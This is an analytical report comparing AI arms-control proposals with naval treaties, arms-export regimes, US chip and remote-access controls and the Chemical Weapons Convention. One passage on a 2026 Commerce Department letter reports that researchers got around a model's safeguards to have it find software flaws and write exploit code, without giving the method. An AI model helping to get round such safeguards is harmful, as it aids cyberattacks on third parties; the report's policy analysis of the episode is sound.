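In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their navies, and their treaty is the best historical test of a production rule. Its text, published in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) in Foreign Relations of the United States, contains all four parts of such a rule. The main item was the capital ship (a battleship or battlecruiser). The unit was the ton of displacement, measured in a standard condition to prevent disputes about fuel. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. The ceilings on replacement tonnage were 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

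The negotiators dealt with existing stock by naming the ships each navy could keep. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed to dispose of their other capital ships, including some still under construction. They had six months to make these ships unfit for combat, for example by removing the guns and ammunition, and 18 months to finish scrapping them. Governments could scrap chips in this way, but nobody can scrap a published model.

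The drafters also closed two loopholes, evidently understanding that a production limit fails if a country can get warships back from abroad or make them from civilian ships. A member could not give or sell a warship that might then join a foreign navy, so it could not leave surplus ships with an ally. Its shipyards could still build warships for non-members, but only within the treaty's size limits and with notice to the other members. Members also could not prepare merchant ships in peacetime for conversion into warships, except by strengthening decks for guns of up to six inches.

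The treaty's limits on capital ships worked for more than a decade, but competition moved to smaller vessels. The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but didn't limit their number, and the powers were soon building cruisers close to the maximum size. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on totals. In the London treaty of 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan accepted limits on their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. In the same treaty, which NavWeaps reproduces as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, all five powers agreed not to begin replacement capital ships until 1937, with an exception for France and Italy. Japan then left the system, and the limits on tonnage lapsed at the end of 1936.

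The treatment of aircraft carriers is perhaps more relevant to AI. The Washington treaty capped their total tonnage too, but it classed all existing carriers as experimental and let navies replace them at any age. It also let each power build two large carriers from capital ships it would otherwise have scrapped. The United States converted the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, and within 20 years the carrier had displaced the battleship as the most important ship in the Pacific. The negotiators had put their tightest limits on the weapon that mattered most in the previous war. Negotiators who capped only AI training runs could make the same mistake if the next advances came from better data or from running models for longer.

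The limit on battleships remained useful even as navies built cruisers, because a given battleship took about as much steel to build in 1930 as in 1922. Compute thresholds become outdated because the number of operations needed to train a model of a given capability falls over time. The naval powers took eight years to extend their limits to cruisers. Over eight years, at the slowest of the three rates in the table, the computation needed to match a training run of 10^26 operations would fall to about 1.5 × 10^22, barely above the level at which the MIRI draft begins to require a report.

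## Rules on transfers and the arms trade

A limit on what states build does little about goods that already exist, so the naval powers of 1922 also agreed not to transfer surplus warships. Governments now restrict transfers in three ways that are easy to confuse. In a treaty, states accept legal duties about what they may send abroad. In a suppliers' group, the states that make a sensitive product agree on a list of items and guidelines, and each government then grants or refuses export licences itself. In a policy of denial, one state uses its export controls to keep a product from a rival.

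A treaty on AI transfers or a suppliers' group would need China to join, because Chinese firms make AI chips, drones and the leading open-weight models. Denying technology to China needs cooperation only from American firms and allies, so a successful chip ban is little evidence that a transfer agreement would succeed.

### The Arms Trade Treaty, Wassenaar and the missile regime

The Arms Trade Treaty, which took effect in 2014, covers eight categories of conventional weapons, from tanks and combat aircraft to rifles, along with their ammunition and parts. A member may not approve an export that would break a UN arms embargo, or export weapons that it knows the buyer would use for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. In other cases it must assess the risk that the weapons would be used to seriously violate humanitarian or human rights law, and refuse the export if that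 risk is overriding. Each government makes this judgement itself, and no international body can overrule it.

More than 110 states belong to the Arms Trade Treaty, including China since 2020. The United States, Israel and Turkey have signed but not ratified it, and the United States announced in 2019 that it would not do so. Russia and India never signed. The treaty therefore does not bind several of the largest arms exporters. Exporters that are bound by it must assess how the buyer would use a weapon, so the treaty applies to an autonomous drone just as it does to a tank. This test is much harder to apply to a software update that makes a remotely piloted drone autonomous after delivery.

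The Wassenaar Arrangement, a suppliers' group, succeeded CoCom, the West's Cold War export-control committee, in 1996. Its 42 members include the United States, Russia, India and most of Europe. They keep one list of munitions and another of dual-use goods, software and technology, and each member promises to control exports of everything on both. Members exchange information about sales and refusals, but none can veto another's sale. China, Taiwan and Israel are not members, though Israel follows the lists voluntarily.

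The dual-use list includes powerful computers, some chip-making equipment and, since 2013, certain tools for operating spyware. It exempts software and technology in the public domain, so an open-weight model would remain uncontrolled even if the members listed model weights. They are unlikely to do so soon, because changes need consensus and Russia has obstructed new entries since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Western governments have responded by adding newer chip-making tools to their national lists in parallel.

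The Missile Technology Control Regime began in 1987, when the United States and six allies set out to stop the spread of missiles that could deliver a nuclear weapon. It now has 35 members, including Russia, India, Turkey and Brazil. Under its guidelines, which are not legally binding, members apply a strong presumption of refusal to Category I systems, which are rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. They have more discretion over Category II, which covers lighter systems and many components. A member that refuses a sale informs the others, which are supposed to consult it before making the same sale. China applied to join in 2004, but the members did not admit it. Iran, Pakistan and North Korea are not members either.

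The regime had some early success. Around 1990 Argentina gave up the Condor II, a ballistic missile it had been developing with Egypt and Iraq, after the United States pressed both Argentina and the European companies that supplied the parts. But in the 1990s North Korea, which had not joined the regime, sold missiles to Iran and Pakistan.

| What crosses the border | Arms Trade Treaty | Wassenaar Arrangement | Missile Technology Control Regime |
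|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weapons | Eight categories | Munitions list | Missiles and drones |
| Chips and computers | No | Powerful computers and some chip-making tools, but not AI chips as a class | Only items for missiles and drones |
| Software | Not as a separate item | For listed goods, and some spyware tools | For listed missiles and drones |
| Model weights | No | No entry, and published software is exempt | No entry |
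| Cloud access | No | No | No |

The two rows with the least coverage are the ones in which nothing physical moves. A customer in one country can remotely use a model or a chip in another, but all three arrangements date from a time when governments worried mainly about shipments.

### Armed drones

Armed drones are the best test so far of how a suppliers' group handles a new weapon. The American MQ-9 Reaper carries about 1,700 kilograms and has a range of about 1,850 kilometres, well inside Category I. Members had chosen the category's 500-kilogram threshold because a simple nuclear warhead weighs about that much. The Reaper is a slow propeller aircraft poorly suited to delivering such a warhead, but the United States still applied the presumption of refusal and for years sold armed versions only to a few close allies.

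Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates bought Chinese armed drones when they could not get American ones. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, China delivered 282 combat drones to 17 countries over roughly the decade to 2022, while the United States delivered 12, all to Britain and France. Turkey then overtook China. It has accounted for 65 per cent of armed-drone exports since 2018, compared with 26 per cent for China and 8 per cent for the United States, according to a dataset from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

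Membership in the regime did not prevent a country from selling armed drones. Turkey has been a member since 1997, but its best-selling drone, the Bayraktar TB2, carries about 150 kilograms, so the presumption of refusal never applied to it. China was not a member, but even if it had joined and followed every guideline, it could have kept selling the Wing Loong II at its own discretion, because that drone carries about 480 kilograms, just under the limit. The limit restricted the largest drones, while buyers who wanted to hit a truck or a gun position could do so with much smaller ones.

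American restraint still had some effect, because the substitutes were often worse. Jordan put its Chinese drones up for sale in 2019. But buyers who turned to China avoided the conditions that the United States attaches to the use of its weapons. UN investigators later linked Chinese-made drones operated by the United Arab Emirates to strikes in Libya, which was under an arms embargo.

The United States gradually reinterpreted its commitments while the regime's text stayed the same. In 2015 the Obama administration allowed armed exports case by case, subject to promises about their use. In July 2020 the first Trump administration announced that it would treat Category I drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, which removed the presumption of refusal for the Reaper. It then proposed to sell 18 Reapers to the Emirates, but the deal stalled. India ordered 31 in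 2024. In September 2025 the second Trump administration went further and began to treat large drones like crewed military aircraft for export purposes. The regime's guidelines are voluntary and each government interprets them for itself, so a supplier that was losing sales could relax the rule without leaving.

Restraint by suppliers therefore works only if all capable suppliers take part. A supplier is capable if its product is good enough for the buyer's purpose, even if it is much worse than the best one. If some capable suppliers stay out, the others only delay the buyer until those suppliers can meet the demand. As the drone trade shows, the limit must also cover the product that matters, because otherwise participating suppliers can meet the demand themselves.

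### From the Diffusion Rule to the H200

American controls on AI chips are a form of denial rather than a suppliers' agreement, but they depend on the same condition. They have changed direction several times since October 2022, when the United States first barred sales of the best chips to China. The Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued the most ambitious version, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026). Countries in the first tier needed no licence, those in the second could expect approval, and those in the third, including China, could expect refusal.

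The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS believed that no model yet met these criteria. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) lists 18 foreign partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, for which applicants could expect approval. For the rest of the world, they could generally expect refusal.

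Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that the rule exempted published weights and any closed model trained with less computation than the largest published one. The second exemption came close to writing the condition about capable suppliers into law. Withholding a model achieves little if anyone can download a more powerful one, and the exemption would have freed more closed models as open ones grew. But it compared models by the number of operations used to train them, which is an increasingly poor guide to what they can do.

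Companies never had to comply with the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, as WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) recounts. The administration also said it would write a replacement, which took 18 months.

Meanwhile, Washington began to allow better chips into China. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The new policy covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations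 a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

An exporter must also show that its sales to China will not delay orders from American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test each shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States. Because this limit is a ratio, Nvidia may sell more to China as it sells more at home. The ratio protects the American lead but does not cap either country's computing power.

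Beijing then held up the sales. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but none had received any, according to Reuters' *US clears Nvidia H200 chip sales to Chinese firms*. Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval* reports that Trump said after his summit with Xi Jinping that China "chose not to" approve the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips. In July a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a very small quantity had reached the mainland and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

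Sales picked up in the autumn and then stopped. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the latest quarter but was no longer shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia did not explain why. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. At roughly $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy only about 80,000, so either most of the chips in Hong Kong came from other sales or the count is wrong.

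Beijing has turned away American chips it could legally buy, which suggests that it does not expect to depend on them for long and that American controls have strengthened its wish for a domestic supply. The refusal does not prove that Chinese chips are already good enough, since some of the firms concerned bought the H200 when they could.

### Smuggling and rented computing

Chinese firms have also been able to use chips they could not buy by smuggling them in or renting time on them abroad. Estimates of smuggling vary widely. Scher and colleagues put the total up to 2025 at 100,000 to a million H100s. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024 alone, with 140,000 as their central figure. Smuggling would be one of China's main sources of advanced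 chips at the high end of these estimates, but only a nuisance to Washington at the low end.

Prosecutions show how the trade works but not how large it is. In one case, the US Justice Department accused two Chinese nationals of moving H100s and H200s through American warehouses using false paperwork, straw buyers and new labels. Gamereactor's *US accuses two Chinese men of smuggling Nvidia chips* reports that prosecutors valued the network's attempted shipments at $160 million or more. At $30,000 per chip, $160 million represents about 5,000 chips, so it would take more than 25 such networks in a year to reach Grunewald and Fist's central estimate.

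Rented computing is even harder to measure, because until recently it appeared to be legal and nobody had to report it. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as sales to China became harder, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data centre capacity over a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

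At about one kilowatt each, three gigawatts could power at most three million H100s. The sites also contained other equipment, and many of their customers were not Chinese. If AI chips rented to Chinese firms used between 5 and 25 per cent of that power, there would be 150,000 to 750,000 of them in Malaysia. Those shares are assumptions, so the result gives only a sense of scale, but it suggests that renting could easily have mattered as much as smuggling. Moonshot's expectation that it would release major models much less often without overseas computing power also supports this.

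A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts renting and formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. In its notice, BIS said that it wanted to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this threshold at about 750 H100s or H200s.

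At full speed, 750 H100s would take about two weeks to complete a training run of 10^24 operations but more than four years to reach 10^26. The threshold therefore allows ordinary commercial work and a good deal of model development, but not training a leading model at a single site. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule counts data centres together if they share work or operate as one pool. A Chinese firm could therefore rent just under the limit from each of several centres and run separate small jobs, but could not legally combine them into one large run.

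The rule also applies to foreign data centres that bought their chips years ago. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that such a centre needs permission if it starts renting too much capacity to Chinese customers. Sellers must obtain evidence that a data centre checks who owns its customers. Holland & Knight note that if the centre does not provide this evidence, the law presumes that the seller knew about the forbidden use. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for chip imports, with an exception for certain American-linked companies. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

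The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider did not send the customer any goods, software or technology. It had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes both points and adds that BIS described the rule as the work of the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS now says that some of this renting has been illegal since 2023, when it first restricted chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. Companies that had relied on the earlier advice could reasonably complain.

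Enforcement has been slow and has sometimes given way to diplomacy. In 2024 the US government began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and large Nvidia customer, over alleged shipments of chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*, but the Commerce Department did not put it on the Entity List until late November 2026. American firms need a licence to supply anyone on that list, and the government usually refuses. Megaspeed says its business was lawful. Outlook India's *US Blacklists Singapore-Based Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Espionage Probe And Alice Huang Ties* reports that Megaspeed was the first addition to the list since October 2025. It also reports that in June the administration had decided not to list DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, to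 avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

Chips come closer than drones to meeting the condition for supply restraint. TSMC, ASML and the three makers of high-bandwidth memory are all in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea or the United States, and buyers who cannot get their products have no equal substitute. This restraint is vulnerable because American allies don't always want to restrict sales as much as Washington does. The MATCH Act, a bill pending in Congress, would press the Netherlands, Japan and other makers of chip-making equipment to match American restrictions on China, and would extend American controls to their products if they did not. This may keep the suppliers aligned for some time, but coercion also gives allied firms a reason to design American parts out of their machines.

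However, China can also supply advanced chips to third countries. Its chips are behind Nvidia's, but a sanctioned state might find them good enough to run a powerful model, just as Turkish and Chinese drones spread across the world despite being inferior to the Reaper. A suppliers' group meant to keep advanced chips from third countries would therefore need China as a member, which is hard to reconcile with denying China the best chips.

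### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government briefly imposed export controls on two AI models instead of on the chips behind them. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They shared the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

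Bloomberg News obtained a copy of the letter and described it in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, published by The Straits Times. Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order included deemed exports, which occur when a foreign national is given access to controlled technology inside the United States, so it applied to a German engineer in San Francisco as well as to a customer in Shanghai. Lutnick gave no specific reason, but he cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

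HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* identifies the document as an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular item. The letter allowed the department to act at once, without writing a general rule or setting a threshold. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the action the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

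Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night and left its other models running. The letter did not require it to cut off Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process that Congress had set out in law. It also complained that it had received only verbal evidence of the problem.

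The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Anthropic says that less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

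Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, and its tests covered only the technique in Amazon's report. They did not show that the weaker models could match Mythos 5 without its safeguards, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. But if the results are right, the government stopped exports of something a foreign supplier was already providing. The Diffusion Rule exempted models weaker than the best open one for the same reason, though the exemption would not necessarily have applied to Fable 5.

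The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a second letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but wider access to Mythos 5 still depended on talks with the government.

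In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to restore the restrictions if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed. Some European lawmakers described Washington's power over access as a "kill switch". OpenAI had meanwhile limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, without any public order.

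It is doubtful whether the letter would have survived in court. Anthropic had sent its customers only the models' answers, not their weights. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog considers whether each answer might count as controlled technology, but notes that the letter concerned the models themselves and that BIS has said potential access to technology is not in itself a release. Rented chips raise a similar difficulty. In June and again in November, the government stretched an export law to cover letting foreigners use technology remotely.

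The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where physical chokepoints exist, and that software has none. This is right for published weights, but it overlooks that a closed model runs on the company's own servers. Those servers are a chokepoint, and Anthropic used it to cut off access within hours. The control was crude because it could not separate hostile foreigners from friendly ones, and its usefulness was doubtful because similar help was available elsewhere.

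The November rule also removed the Diffusion Rule's unenforced control on weights, according to Holland & Knight. As of December 2026, the United States has detailed rules for the chips that train a model and for remote access to those chips, but no general threshold above which the resulting weights need a licence. It can still send another letter. Foreign governments have no published way to tell which American models they can rely on, which makes the present practice a poor starting point for an international rule.

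Restraint in sharing model weights currently fails the condition that all capable suppliers take part, because Chinese laboratories publish models only months behind the best American ones. One publisher can supply the whole world, so a group that included nine out of ten suppliers would achieve almost nothing. A similar group for chips would at least make them scarcer and more expensive.

On the other hand, only a few companies can train a leading model, and nearly all of them are American or Chinese. If Washington and Beijing both required models to be tested before publication, they could cover most of the world's capable suppliers without the consent of 40 other governments. China's proposed export ban on AI hacking tools and DeepSeek's new publication policy suggest that this is possible. Such an agreement would apply only to future models, and it would last only until a company in a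 third country could afford to train a comparable model.

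## Legitimate competition and what the rules must leave free

If Washington and Beijing agreed to test models before publication, the agreement would apply to many companies that do not want to be involved with weapons. The fourth premise is that rules on production and transfer can leave legitimate competition free. Everyone can accept this premise while "legitimate competition" remains undefined. Negotiators need a definition that does not depend on the rules they are writing, because if the term meant whatever an agreement permits, the premise would hold even for a treaty that closed every data centre.

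### Competition between firms, economies and armed forces

Firms compete for customers by making better models, charging less or giving their models away. States compete for economic advantage by subsidising chip factories, training engineers and promoting their own technical standards. Armed forces compete by buying better radar, faster logistics and more accurate weapons. All three kinds of competition can be lawful, but each has limits. A firm may not steal a rival's model weights, trade law restricts some subsidies, and humanitarian law forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians.

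Under a workable definition, competition is legitimate if it is already lawful and does not depend on the capability the parties have agreed to give up. The agreement must therefore define that capability narrowly, since a broad term like "military AI" would include software that schedules aircraft repairs.

Lawful competition can still be dangerous. No law forbids a navy from using AI to track a rival's missile submarines, even though success would make a first strike more tempting. An agreement may therefore have to restrict some previously legitimate activities, and the parties should say so openly and bargain over them. A commitment to leave legitimate competition free can mean only that the rules will restrict no more than the danger requires.

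A rule can spare one of these kinds of competition and weigh heavily on another.

| Rule | Between firms | Between economies | Between armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ceiling on training runs | Heavy: no new leading models | Heavy for a country trying to catch up | Light for forces that use small, specialised models |
| Duty to report large runs | Light: paperwork and some risk of leaks | Light | Heavy for secret programmes |
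| Denial of chips to one country | Heavy for its firms and their suppliers | Heavy for that country, helpful to its rivals | Slows that country's forces |
| Ban on one type of autonomous weapon | Almost none | Light, apart from lost arms exports | Heavy for forces that planned to use it |

A government's claim that its rule "protects commerce" may be true for its own companies but not for another country's economy. Denying another country chips is the hardest rule to defend as neutral, because it also gives the denying country an economic advantage, whether or not that was the aim.

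### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Chemical firms make the ingredients of poison gas in large quantities for ordinary purposes. Triethanolamine is used in shampoo, but it can also be made into a form of mustard gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, bans the weapons but lets the factories keep operating. It is the closest precedent for limiting a weapon inside a large civilian industry.

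The central idea of the Chemical Weapons Convention is the general-purpose criterion. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against gas, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The ban therefore covers a new poison as soon as someone invents it. Chlorine is commonly used to treat water and is on none of the convention's lists, but the Syrian air force still broke the convention when it dropped cylinders of chlorine on towns.

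Inspectors cannot see intentions, so the convention also sorts chemicals into three schedules by their danger and commercial use. The examples below come from *Controlled Chemicals*, a guide by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention.

| Schedule | Example | Duty to declare | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: very few peaceful uses | Ricin, a poison with uses in medical research | Licensed facilities; a country may make at most one tonne a year and hold at most one tonne | Declared facilities |
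| 2: some commercial uses | Thiodiglycol, for mustard gas or ink | Above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Above ten times the declaration level |
| 3: wide commercial use | Phosgene, for poison gas or plastics | Above 30 tonnes | Above 200 tonnes |

An ink maker that uses 900 kilograms of thiodiglycol a year has nothing to declare. At 5 tonnes it must file a declaration, and at 15 tonnes it is also subject to inspection. Plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals must also declare themselves. In its guidance for firms, the UK government (2016) explains that these plants are relevant because their production capabilities are versatile.

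The inspections are fairly light. For Schedule 2, FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VII*, a copy of the convention's text, requires at least 48 hours' notice to the country and normally limits a visit to 96 hours. For Schedule 3, FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VIII* provides for five days' notice and a one-day visit. Firms report their Schedule 3 output only in broad ranges, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, so competitors could learn little from the figures.

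The annex also limits how many inspections a country can receive each year at its Schedule 3 and unlisted-chemical sites. The limit is three plus 5 per cent of the number of these sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 sites can therefore receive at most eight inspections a year, and one with 1,000 sites at most 20. This protects large industries from disruption, but inspectors would need at least 50 years to visit all 1,000 sites once.

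The paperwork required under the Chemical Weapons Convention is a permanent but modest burden. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* puts the number of organisations that supply information each year at about 350. Nearly three decades after the convention took effect, the OPCW still tracks who has filed, as in its *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026).

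Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. To sell a Schedule 3 chemical to a non-member, they must obtain a certificate from its government that rules out resale and names the end user, quantity and purpose. According to a WTO publication, the convention's measures have helped to prevent proliferation and bring in more members. In return for these limits, members get a promise in Article XI that the convention will not hamper their economic or technological development.

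The convention's promise to industry has held up well, but the convention has been less effective against determined governments. Members destroyed the last of their declared stockpiles in 2023, but Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013, and Western governments hold Russia responsible for nerve-agent poisonings in 2018 and 2020.

### What would carry over to AI

Negotiators could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's principle that scrutiny should rise with danger and fall with civilian use. They could require nothing of a university cluster, a yearly form from a medium-sized data centre, and inspections only at the largest sites. The convention's rule on unlisted chemicals is an even closer parallel, because it covers plants for what they could make, and a data centre likewise matters for what it could do as well as what it is doing now. Companies could also report their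 chip counts in broad ranges, which would help them keep the exact numbers from competitors.

The general-purpose criterion is harder to apply to AI because it depends on a forbidden purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids all its members to wage chemical warfare, but most governments want AI for their armed forces and consider such use lawful. An AI agreement would have to forbid particular purposes, such as launching nuclear weapons without a human decision. Such a rule would be narrower, but new models would not make it outdated.

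The Chemical Weapons Convention's quantity test would work for chips but not for model weights. A firm that holds 50 tonnes of a nerve-agent ingredient for a small ink business looks suspicious because it has far more than the business needs. No quantity of model weights is suspicious in this way, because a single copy is enough for either a hospital or a criminal gang.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules of controlled chemicals depend on chemistry changing slowly. Members first added chemicals to them in 2019, after the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok nerve agent. A list of dangerous AI models would need revision several times a year. The great powers also value AI far more than they valued poison gas.

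### Peaceful use in exchange for restraint

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a more explicit trade. States that give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy under Article IV, and other members promise to help them with equipment and knowledge. An AI agreement might offer computing time, models for medicine or help with cyber defence to states that accept limits on dangerous uses.

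The bargain grew out of Atoms for Peace, the programme President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations in December 1953. Critics say it spread the means to make the weapons it was supposed to prevent. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that technology and trained people from that period sometimes ended up in weapons programmes, and conclude that such frameworks spread dual-use technology to states determined to turn it into weapons. They disclose that Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, which is a reason to check the argument against other evidence.

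India is the clearest case in their favour. Canada supplied a research reactor in the 1950s, the United States supplied heavy water for it, and India promised to use both peacefully. India then used plutonium from the reactor in its nuclear test of 1974, which it called a peaceful explosion.

Political scientists disagree about how typical India was. Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Nicholas Miller found in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. He argues that this is because such programmes make a weapons effort easier to detect and give a government more to lose from sanctions.

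Both findings can be true because Fuhrmann studied assistance and Miller studied energy programmes. Together they suggest offering services that end when cooperation does. A supplier keeps some influence by fuelling a country's reactor, but not by training its physicists. In AI, providing remote access to a model or data centre is like supplying fuel, and publishing weights is like training physicists. Recipients would worry about being cut off, as Anthropic's customers were in June 2026.

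### The charge of discrimination

China objects to technology controls in much the same terms developing countries have used for decades. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 states that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, and opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries" from doing so. In December 2022 China also filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization against American chip controls, which the United States defends on national security grounds.

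In 2021, China sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution expressing concern about "undue restrictions on exports to developing countries" of goods and technology for peaceful purposes. Many developing countries supported it, and most Western governments opposed it. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing states, has raised the same concern at conferences on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

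The argument is strongest where a state has accepted every duty in a treaty and still faces refusals from a suppliers' group it could not join. Members of the chemical convention had Article XI, yet the Australia Group kept its separate export controls. In 1992 the group promised to review these controls, aiming to remove them for states that fully complied with the convention, but they remain more than 30 years later. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, as Kreps and colleagues' volume recounts, shut India out of sensitive trade until 2008, when it granted India a contested exemption from its rules. India had not joined the nuclear treaty, so states that had could fairly ask what they had gained by joining.

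Developing countries also have a material interest in wide access. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, expects much of AI to be fairly easy to copy once someone has paid for the original work, which would benefit the poorest regions. A rule that makes copying harder would reduce that benefit.

Suppliers reply that the treaties forbid members to help anyone make the banned weapons, and that governments use licensing to keep that promise. They also argue that they refuse few applications and that companies sell sensitive goods more readily to buyers they trust. Argentina, South Africa and India once complained about supplier groups and later joined some of them. China has required export licences for certain drones since 2023 and for several rare earths since 2025.

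The reply works for a control that any buyer can satisfy by meeting published conditions, but it works poorly for American chip controls, which start from the buyer's nationality. A Chinese hospital and a Chinese missile designer do not pose the same danger, but no treaty exists that would let either escape the restrictions. That is an argument for negotiating one, though the US government would still have reason to doubt the hospital's promise not to share its chips.

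### What chip controls have cost

The controls have hurt some sellers. In 2024, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reported that American firms whose Chinese customers came under export controls had lost an average of about $857 million in market value around the announcement, or $130 billion in total. These firms also became less profitable and employed fewer people. The loss in market value reflects investors' expectations, however, including fear of further controls or retaliation.

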